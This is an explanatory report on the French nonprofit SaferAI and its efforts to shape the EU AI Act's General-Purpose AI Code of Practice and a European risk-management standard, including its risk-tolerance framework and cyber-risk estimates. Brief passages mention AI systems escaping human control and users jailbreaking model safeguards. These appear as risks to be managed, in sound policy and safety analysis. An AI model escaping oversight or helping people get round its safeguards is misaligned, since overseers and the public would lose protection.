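# SaferAI's work on EU AI Act standards and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

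## SaferAI and the two sets of EU rules it has tried to shape

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its staff want AI developers to handle risk roughly as the aviation and nuclear power industries do, by setting a limit in advance, estimating each model's risk, and holding back any model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit.

The organisation has tried to get this approach into two documents under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text for companies that build large general-purpose models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The other is prEN 18228, a draft European standard on AI risk management. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing it.

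### Staff and funding

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, and Adam Gleave, who gave it a grant through the funding platform Manifund, dates its start to 2023. Campos had already co-founded EffiSciences, which trains people in responsible AI. He no longer seems to run SaferAI. SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025), a page from a Singapore conference on AI, listed him as chief executive in April 2025, and he still described himself as running the organisation in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), a talk released that August. An undated and presumably later profile on the OECD's AI site, *Siméon Campos*, lists him only as founder and board member. Henry Papadatos is managing director, according to *Henry Papadatos* on the same site. He already held that title under Campos, so he is probably now in charge.

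James Gealy heads the work on standards. He previously spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where, according to the OECD profile *James Gealy*, he trained satellite operators and worked on the testing and launch of cargo craft for the International Space Station. He also co-leads JTC 21's project on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. Malcolm Murray was head of research when Gleave made his grant, and led the work on quantifying AI risk. He had more than ten years' experience in risk management and had been a managing vice president at Gartner, a business research firm. Gleave wrote while Campos was still executive director, so Murray's title may have changed since.

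SaferAI's funding is only partly public. It told Gleave that it had several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety world but could not publish a detailed list, so an outsider cannot check whether any funder has a stake in the rules SaferAI works on. Gleave gave SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to donate. The leadership planned to spend the next $300,000 on machine-learning researchers and a salary for Campos, who had been living on other grants, and thought it could use more than €2 million in total. SaferAI also advises companies. Campos said in his talk that it helped write the risk management framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI also grades other developers' frameworks.

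Gleave thought well of the team but was concerned that it had grown fast under inexperienced leaders and was working on standards, company ratings and policy advice at once. Its senior people had mostly worked in neighbouring fields (aviation standards, labour policy, risk management outside AI), so combining their knowledge would take a good deal of coordination.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

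The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for AI models. A system is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained network underneath, and thousands of applications may use the same one.

Among AI systems, those that the Act classes as high-risk carry the heaviest duties. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Others qualify because they are safety components of products that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, run a risk management system, look after the quality of their training data and protect the system against attack. The technical detail should come from harmonised standards, which European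 standards bodies write at the Commission's request to turn a law's requirements into specifications. The Commission's request for the AI Act covers ten aspects of AI, by the count of its Joint Research Centre, including risk management.

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model is presumed to belong to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The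 think tank interface estimates that about 33 models exceeded this threshold in mid-2025.

The Code covers these obligations. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to SaferAI's work, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

The Act covers risk management for both high-risk systems and the most capable models, but the working details for each are in separate documents with different legal effects.

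### What a provider gains by following each document

Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman explains, EU legislators have kept product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. A company does not have to use these standards, but if it does, it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

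Article 40 of the AI Act applies this presumption to AI, with two conditions. The presumption arises only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, and it extends only to what the standard covers. If a standard covers only part of a requirement, the provider has to prove compliance with the rest in some other way.

Article 40 covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, so a harmonised standard for those models would carry the same presumption of conformity. As a fallback, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" under Article 41, which give the same presumption for systems and models.

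The Code works differently. Two days after it came out, SaferAI's Papadatos incorrectly wrote in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity" with Articles 53 and 55, which set out the obligations for general-purpose models. He presented this as a strong reason to sign.

As a statement of law this is wrong. Under Article 55(2), providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is available. The presumption appears in the next sentence, and it belongs to providers who comply with harmonised standards. Article 53(4) makes the same arrangement for the duties of all general-purpose providers. Article 56, which is about how the AI Office should get codes written and what they should cover, adds no presumption either. (The AI Office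 is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.)

Recital 41 of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital then cites Article 54(2), apparently in error for 55(2), since Article 54 is about providers' representatives in the EU. Recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves, but this one agrees with the articles.

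Like Papadatos, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said the Code gives signatories a presumption of conformity and called this a strong incentive to sign. But signatories get no such presumption, as lawyers pointed out in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and, less than two weeks after the Code was published, in Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). Campos was roughly right in his August talk when he called the Code a kind of standard "even though technically it's not a standard".

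Papadatos overstated the reward for signing, but the mistake probably doesn't matter much to a company deciding in 2025 whether to sign, because signing still has benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A signatory that does what the Code asks is unlikely to face a dispute over its choice of methods. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by what Recital 117 of the Act calls "alternative adequate means", which nobody has specified in advance. By Campos's account, nearly all the large Western developers signed, with Meta the main exception.

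The mistake matters more for what comes later, because the Code is designed as a stopgap. If the standards bodies produce a harmonised standard for general-purpose models and the AI Office finds it suitable, providers who follow it will have the presumption of conformity that signatories of the Code lack, and the provision that lets providers rely on the Code will no longer apply. Anyone who wants lasting influence over how developers of the most capable models manage risk would have to care about that standard as well.

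The 2026 amendment also removed one way the Code could have gained legal weight. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The legislators withdrew that power, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result.

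### When the obligations apply

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce them against new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Obligations begin for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing |
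| 2 August 2028 | Obligations begin for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law |

For the year between the first two dates, the obligations were law but the AI Office could not yet punish providers for ignoring them. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) described this staggered start when the Code came out, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the later deadline for older models. That year has ended, and a company that breaks the rules now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Papadatos doubted in 2025 that this would be enough, since many AI companies already spend far more than they earn and might treat the fine as one more cost.

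The European Union's amendment delayed the Act's two dates for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. If a high-risk system is already on the market when its date arrives, the Act will apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

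The legislators listed late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the main reasons for the delay. Without standards, they argued, compliance would cost companies far more than necessary. The Joint Research Centre had already reported that drafting was slower than participants expected, and that they had trouble agreeing even on which standards to write and what each should cover. SaferAI's two projects are therefore now on different schedules. The Safety and Security chapter is in force and can be enforced, while no one will need JTC 21's risk management standard until the end of 2027.

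### Why a small nonprofit works on such documents

The sentence in Article 55 that matters most to SaferAI requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A company could satisfy those words with a few benchmark scores and a paragraph of reassurance, or with a full estimate of how likely its model is to help someone kill a thousand people. CSET also complains that it is unclear what the wording means in practice. The Code is meant to fill that gap, and harmonised standards do the same for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Because the legislators wrote only goals, whoever drafts the Code and the standards has a large part in deciding what counts as reaching them.

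Campos gave a more practical reason in his talk. Before the Code, a researcher with a good new method for measuring AI risk had to persuade a company to adopt it, and if the method cost anything, the company would probably refuse. But several of the Code's measures call for "state-of-the-art" practice. The researcher can now take the method to the AI Office, and Campos thought there was a substantial chance that the office would ask companies to use it within eight to twelve months. He also said he was surprised by how much more weight company representatives gave the Code than voluntary promises, such as those developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

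Campos's evidence for this is private conversation, and he had an interest in the conclusion. He listed risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could lead to harm) and risk estimation among the areas where outside research could do most to complete the Code, and added that SaferAI was working on both. His argument is still reasonable. As he also remarked, few people know much about managing the risks of the most advanced models, so a handful of specialists can hope to be heard on a technical text, though not on the law itself.

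Gleave warned that AI companies lobby hard against the safety standards that civil society proposes, and that much of SaferAI's work could have no effect even if the team did it well. Campos did not expect the EU alone to make the worst developers good at managing risk. He was more hopeful that the Code might push careful companies to develop methods that nobody has yet.

SaferAI has had a more direct role in the European standard than in the Code. Gealy helps lead the project that writes the standard, while Papadatos submitted comments on the Code through a public process that involved more than 1,400 stakeholders.

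## What SaferAI wants the rules to require

SaferAI set out its position most fully in February 2025, during the drafting of the Code, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper is written for AI developers rather than lawmakers, but SaferAI wants EU rules to require what it asks of developers there.

By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy, and thirteen more companies had promised one at the Seoul summit. These policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, meaning the company tests whether a model can do something dangerous and adds safeguards if it can. Campos and colleagues found that the policies generally did not say how much risk the company would accept, estimate the risk even roughly, or search for risks systematically. The lack of a risk limit worried them most. Without one, a company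 can follow its own policy while risk rises with each more capable model and the safeguards fall further behind.

Part of the evidence for this comes from SaferAI itself. It rates companies' safety policies and has analysed twelve of them, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an undated post by its staff on the forum LessWrong. Campos said in his August 2025 talk that companies had each picked different practices and that none was better than the others in every respect.

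*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also criticizes capability thresholds, because finding a dangerous capability shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is. It adds that many companies ask only how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as their competitors' models. If the baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. Papadatos and Gealy co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support.

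### The four components

The framework's components are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

To identify risks, a developer reviews those already in the literature and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer also has internal and external testers probe the model without a fixed list of dangers, because a new ability can change the risks. For example, a model that can read very long texts might help with dangerous biology that it never learned in training. The developer then models the risks scenario by scenario, giving priority to the most severe and probable harms.

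Analysis and evaluation is where the developer sets a limit on risk and works out what the limit implies for its tests and safeguards.

Treatment covers the safeguards. Some protect the model from theft, and others, such as input and output filters, limit what users can do with it. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer also needs positive evidence that it won't cause any. Campos and colleagues admit that in early 2025 nobody had shown how to get strong evidence of this for large language models.

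For governance, SaferAI wants a senior manager to own each risk. A chief risk officer would advise and challenge these managers but own no risks. The board would oversee the managers, and independent auditors would test whether the process works.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this before the final training run. Good security takes a long time to build, and a team that analyses risk just before a launch will be under commercial pressure to compromise.

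### From a limit on risk to limits on models

The limit, called a risk tolerance, is a level of risk that the developer commits in advance not to exceed. Ideally it combines probability and severity, as in "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage". Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept a description of the harm with a probability attached, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% figure is only an illustration.

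Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the developer translates it into measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for risk, usually a model's score on a dangerous task. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get round them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, the developer must pause development until they can.

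Risk modelling connects each pair to the tolerance. For instance, experts might work out which hacking task a model would have to be able to do before it raised a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A score on such tasks corresponds to a real-world risk, unlike an ordinary benchmark score.

The following example is invented, apart from the 10% tolerance. Ten groups try to damage critical infrastructure each year, and none would succeed without AI. Based on a new model's score on hacking tasks, experts estimate that the model would give each group an independent 4% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.96^10, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%, more than three times the tolerance.

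The developer then adds safeguards that stop 80% of this help. Each group's chance falls to 0.8% and the yearly risk to about 8%, so the developer may release the model. The control threshold for a model with this score is the minimum share of the help, s, that safeguards must stop. Solving 1 − (1 − 0.04 × (1 − s))^10 = 0.10 gives a threshold of about 74%.

Campos and colleagues write that fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. In the example this is because all three appear in the same equation:

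| Each group's chance before safeguards | Share of the help that safeguards stop | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 34% |
| 4% | 80% | 8% |
| 4% | 74% | 10% |
| 2.1% | 50% | 10% |
| 4% | 50% | 18% |

If the developer can stop only half of the help, it can stay within the tolerance only by holding back any model that gives each group more than about a 2.1% chance. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. If the developer releases the 4% model anyway, it has accepted an 18% risk, whether or not it calculated it. SaferAI's complaint about current practice is roughly that developers accept risks in this way.

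The answer also depends on the risk model being right. If twenty groups try each year instead of ten, safeguards that stop 74% of the help leave a yearly risk of 19%, and the developer needs to stop about 87% to bring the risk back to what it was with ten groups.

### Who should set the tolerance

SaferAI thinks regulators should set the limit on acceptable risk through a democratic process. Campos and colleagues point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than aircraft makers, set the limit at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No regulator had set such a limit for AI when they wrote. In the meantime, they propose that companies set and document their own limits, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

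The case for involving regulators is strong, because no one can calculate how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, make this point about high-risk systems, the area that JTC 21's standard covers. They call such decisions unavoidably value-laden and want guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. They also describe how the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risk "as far as possible", whatever the cost. The bodies that certify devices then no longer knew when a maker had done enough, and some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. If the law leaves the limit vague, companies will still set one privately, which is a good argument for SaferAI's interim arrangement.

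Still, a company that sets its own limit can change it when it becomes inconvenient. As an example, Campos said that ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard for such models to withstand insiders. Anthropic said it had changed its mind about the risk, but Campos suspected that the company was also not ready to meet the old standard.

Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but a company can limit only its own share. If five developers each keep to 10% a year, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of their models enables an attack in a given year is about 41%. Someone with authority over the companies therefore has to divide up the total. Company-set limits would usefully show outsiders how much risk each developer is willing to take, but they can't serve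 the same purpose as the aviation limit.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Campos and colleagues conceded in 2025 that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below a set tolerance. If so, it is fair to ask whether a rule should require such estimates.

Sceptics of numerical risk estimates can find most of their arguments in a paper by Ziosi and colleagues, who warn that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every point. A number can look more precise than the knowledge behind it, and officials may then use it to compare very different risks or to allocate resources. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Discrimination and human rights violations are hard to capture in any kind of estimate. Even a single risk, such as cyberattack, covers a set of scenarios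 that affect one another, and it is unclear how one number should represent them all.

Adding up different kinds of risk is harder still. There is no agreed way to combine economic damage, deaths and lost trust, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are low. This complicates the approach of Campos and colleagues, who describe the tolerance as a "budget" that a developer can divide among different capabilities.

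The tests used to make the estimates have problems too. Small changes in a prompt can change the results, and testers may miss abilities that attackers with better tools would find. If a rule requires a numerical estimate, the company will produce one, but it will have chosen many of the assumptions itself. In the invented example, a developer whose safeguards stop 74% of the help would only have to argue for ten groups rather than twenty.

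SaferAI replies that rough explicit estimates are better than implicit ones because other people can find the mistakes in them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses the history of nuclear power as its main evidence. American regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that severe accidents were improbable, which required estimates of their probability. WASH-1400 provided those estimates in 1975. The study drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979.

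But critics could now challenge particular assumptions, and later analysts could improve on them. The study also traced much of the risk to seemingly minor events rather than the large failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 unfolded this way. The commission eventually set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

This history is good evidence for writing estimates down and publishing them. It is weaker evidence for making a product's release depend on them immediately, because the nuclear regulator did not fully trust its own first estimates. Reactors are also an easier case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed.

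SaferAI would accept ranges instead of exact figures. Campos said in his talk that a range, such as a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people, would be extremely valuable to governments. With that range, a regulator would know that the model exceeds a tolerance of 0.1% and is within a tolerance of 20%, but not whether it is within a tolerance of 5%.

### SaferAI's own estimates

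SaferAI has tried to do what it asks of companies. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts used results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate a single risk factor. SaferAI's researchers then built full models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

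Each model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The paper estimates these quantities for attackers without AI, then for attackers whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws.

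The team invited 43 security experts to make the estimates with AI, and nine accepted. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and their work took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

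With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because Claude's ranges were often narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and so left out some rare, very costly cases. At least some of the fall therefore probably comes from how the damage was estimated.

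Claude also estimated the scenario that the human experts had covered. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases the experts predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and think the models are more useful for comparisons. In the ransomware scenario, for example, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher privileges on a system than at moving through the victim's network. With late-2025 AI, they fail more often at moving through the network, which could help a defender decide what to protect.

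The models leave out safeguards, which is their most important omission for the framework. They assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so they estimate how risk grows with capability but not how much a developer's safeguards reduce it. A developer needs both estimates to set a control threshold. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, but have not yet estimated it.

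A reader named Fabien, commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, doubted that it helps to break the question into parts. Fabien thought experts might do better if asked directly for the total damage, because they would allow for things the models leave out, such as attacks multiplying when they are profitable and victims then spending more on defence. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from, but admitted that it had not compared the two approaches.

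GovAI, another research group, asked experts broader questions of this kind in its 2026 study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. When the experts were asked to suppose that AI able to build such worms was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more that year roughly tripled. GovAI reported high uncertainty and a small sample, so asking experts directly does not solve the problem.

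Jackson and colleagues, including Papadatos and Murray, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found two difficulties that better questions alone won't fix. First, the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so analysts can't check these models against records as they can with flood risk models. Second, modellers can cover only some of the ways to cause harm, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk.

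A lower bound on risk can show that a model exceeds the risk tolerance, but not that it is within it. If the estimate is above the tolerance, the developer should not release the model. A developer would want permission to release when the estimate is below the tolerance, but the true risk could still be above it. The estimates can still help a developer choose between safeguards, because the same safeguard may be most effective in risk models that give different totals for the damage. So it seems reasonable for a rule to require developers to make estimates and show regulators the assumptions, but not yet to treat an estimate below the tolerance as proof that a model is safe enough.

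The Code asks for risk estimates, which can be qualitative or numerical. SaferAI is now applying its numerical method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One of its staff told Fabien that for loss of control, SaferAI is pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

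## The Code of Practice: what SaferAI sought and what the final text says

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code through four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered the most capable models. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance inside companies.

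The drafting moved quickly. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and participants had two weeks to comment. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025 and on the third on 30 March, and the final text followed in July. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model providers also had more than ten workshops of their own with the chairs, by Campos's count.

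SaferAI's known role in drafting the Code was modest. Malcolm Murray sat in the working group on risk governance, and Papadatos sent in comments. SaferAI does not seem to have published its submissions on any of the drafts, so an outsider can't tell which sentences it asked for. The providers' joint comments on the second draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, are marked confidential but publicly available in the German parliament's lobbying register. The best substitute for SaferAI's submissions is the framework it published in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. Papadatos's article and Campos's talk came after the Code was final, so they show what SaferAI thought of the result but not what it had requested.

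### The final chapter and SaferAI's framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text, which has ten commitments. A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead.

| What SaferAI wants | What the final chapter requires |
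|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Yes, for every systemic risk the company identifies |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Yes, but a label such as "moderate" is enough |
| Testing without a fixed list of dangers | Yes |
| A risk tolerance fixed in advance | Tiers fixed in advance, which the company defines by capability |
| Measurable thresholds for safeguards | Tests of the safeguards, but no threshold |
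| External evaluation of models | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Named risk owners and a separate risk officer | One accepted way to meet a broader duty |
| Independent audit of the process | Internal assurance, with external assurance "as appropriate" |
| Most risk work before the final training run | Light tests during development, full assessment before release |

The most important difference is over risk tolerance. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a company to define its tiers by what the model can do, but makes including risk estimates optional. A company could therefore put a model in its top tier once the model can complete a certain hacking task unaided, without stating what chance of an attack it would accept.

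The company must estimate the risk separately and take the estimate into account. But an estimate of "moderate" can't be compared with a numerical limit, even if the company has one. Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that companies must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable, which is only loosely true.

The AI Office has some ways to challenge a company that sets lax tiers. Each company must explain to the AI Office why its tiers keep risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss what a model can do. If a company changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company could still relax a rule shortly before a release, as Anthropic did with its security standard, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasons. Anthropic's change would also conflict with the Code,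 which requires protection against insiders. Unlike an aviation regulator, however, the AI Office would have no agreed limit on risk to use when disputing a company's reasons.

SaferAI's key control indicators are mostly missing too. A company must describe the safeguards each tier requires and test whether its safeguards work, including against people trying to bypass them, but it doesn't have to say in advance how well they must perform. Campos's example of a useful commitment was a prediction that fewer than one person a month would jailbreak the model, which someone could later check.

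SaferAI got more of what it wanted on method. Companies must use risk modelling and risk estimation techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A company therefore can't defend a poor risk model by showing that its competitors' models are no better. The wording is about as favourable as SaferAI, which develops such techniques, could have hoped for, though its effect depends largely on whether the AI Office enforces it.

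On governance, Campos told his audience that the Code makes an executive responsible for each risk and requires a committee that focuses only on these risks. The text is looser than that. It requires companies to define clear responsibilities at every level and describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient. In that arrangement, executives own the risks, a board committee or another suitable body oversees them, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process without running research or products. This is very close to SaferAI's proposal, but a company can choose another structure if it can show that responsibilities are clear.

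### How the requests fared from draft to draft

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included risk modelling in outline, committing signatories to identify the pathways by which a model could cause harm and the probability of harm through each. Its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named risk modelling as one suitable method and made risk estimation a separate measure. The final text requires risk modelling with state-of-the-art methods.

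In the first draft, the rules on risk owners required companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk to executives and the board. The second draft added a chief risk officer for larger companies, along with internal auditors who report to a board committee. It credited these ideas to the Institute of Internal Auditors' "Three Lines" model, which divides the roles much as SaferAI's framework does. The second draft mentioned the chief risk officer only in a list of performance indicators, and the chairs dropped all such indicators from the third draft. The final text mentions the officer again, as an example.

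The provisions on risk tolerance moved away from what SaferAI wanted. The second draft required companies to define, for every risk, a tier at which it would be unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, companies were to define their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and to follow any AI Office guidance on where the unacceptable level lies. That sentence would have allowed the AI Office to set something like the limit that SaferAI wants from regulators. The final measure on tiers has no equivalent, and there is only a general recital that companies should read the chapter together with AI Office guidance.

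This history makes it hard to credit SaferAI with the parts of the Code that resemble its framework. The first draft, published three months before the framework, already included pathways to harm, probabilities, a tier for intolerable risk, executive responsibility and independent testing. SaferAI may have argued for these things earlier, but so may many others among the 427 who answered the consultation. The drafters said their sources for the first draft included the G7's code of conduct and the promises companies made in Seoul. For the second draft, they said their main aim on risk assessment was to match existing risk management standards.

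Most of the resemblance comes from those standards. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, already lists the steps of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and the AI framework from NIST, the American standards agency, covers much of the same material. Several companies' safety policies had tiers with matching safeguards before the Code was drafted. Campos said chemical plants, airlines and nuclear operators all ended up with much the same steps. He did not claim SaferAI wrote any of the Code, and said the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's framework.

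The best evidence that SaferAI had some influence is that risk modelling went from an example to a requirement after SaferAI published its framework and while it was taking part in the process. The field is also small, and Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, later wrote a paper on risk management with Papadatos and Gealy. But hundreds of others commented in the same months, and the text got weaker on the limit that matters most to SaferAI.

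### The gaps that SaferAI's staff described

Papadatos sees a gap in letting companies choose how much risk is acceptable. He concedes that regulators would struggle to set thresholds for every risk while the science is so young, and wants later laws to set them.

He also wrote that the Code leaves out models that companies use only internally, because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market. This worries him because an AI system that escapes human control might well do so inside the company that built it. He is right about the main duties, but the final chapter covers more than his summary suggests. Signatories may continue to develop or use a model, including internally, only if its risks are acceptable. They must also run light tests during development and protect unreleased models from theft.

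The firm deadlines, however, all depend on a release. A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market and must normally report to the AI Office by then, so a model it never releases may trigger neither deadline. The second draft was stricter because it required an assessment before a company deployed a model "internally or externally". This gap matters more if companies now keep their strongest models in-house for longer.

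Campos described the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models without complaint, as a way to concentrate effort on the most capable models, though it is often counted among the Code's weaknesses. He explained that if Anthropic shows that its largest model is safe, it will have little extra to do for smaller models with similar safeguards. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip external evaluation and needn't publish a summary of its report.

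There are two reasons to be less relaxed about this than Campos is. First, any model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This matters less as those models age, but the second problem could last. A company may compare each model with the previous one, and the text seems to put no limit on how many times in a row it can do so. The company must check each time that the risk hasn't materially increased, but smaller increases could add up.

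Campos's strongest criticism was about whistleblowers. He said that protection for them was in three drafts and "died in the last draft", probably because a large company objected, though he wasn't sure. The second draft had a separate commitment that required companies with more than 50 employees to set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days, respond within three months and protect the whistleblower from retaliation. In the final text, a ban on retaliation and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy remain only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

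The Code did become weaker, but whistleblowers lost less legal protection than Campos's wording implies. The second draft mostly restated duties under the EU's whistleblowing directive, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies that directive to breaches of the Act whatever the Code says. Campos mentioned the directive but doubted that it would do much. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter also pointed to the limits of existing protection and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for reports about AI.

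### Objections from industry and civil society

Many of the providers' objections appear in the chairs' notes to the second draft. Providers said that few organisations could yet evaluate models, that compulsory external tests might be needless and onerous, and that such tests could become a system of prior approval, which the AI Act does not create for these models. They also feared that sending reports to the AI Office before a release could lead to prior approval. Some respondents opposed a rule that the report must match the document the company used for its own decision, because they thought legal departments might then demand strict approval before staff could study systemic risks.

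That last argument is sound, because a rule that discourages companies from looking for risks would defeat its purpose. The chairs accepted the argument and dropped the rule. They also made the report due at release rather than before it, and the final text lets a company acting in good faith delay the report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim one.

Industry got less of what it wanted on external testing. The second draft required external tests before release only if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond what was already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the model. The final text requires them by default, unless the model is similarly safe or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception addresses the complaint about scarce evaluators fairly directly.

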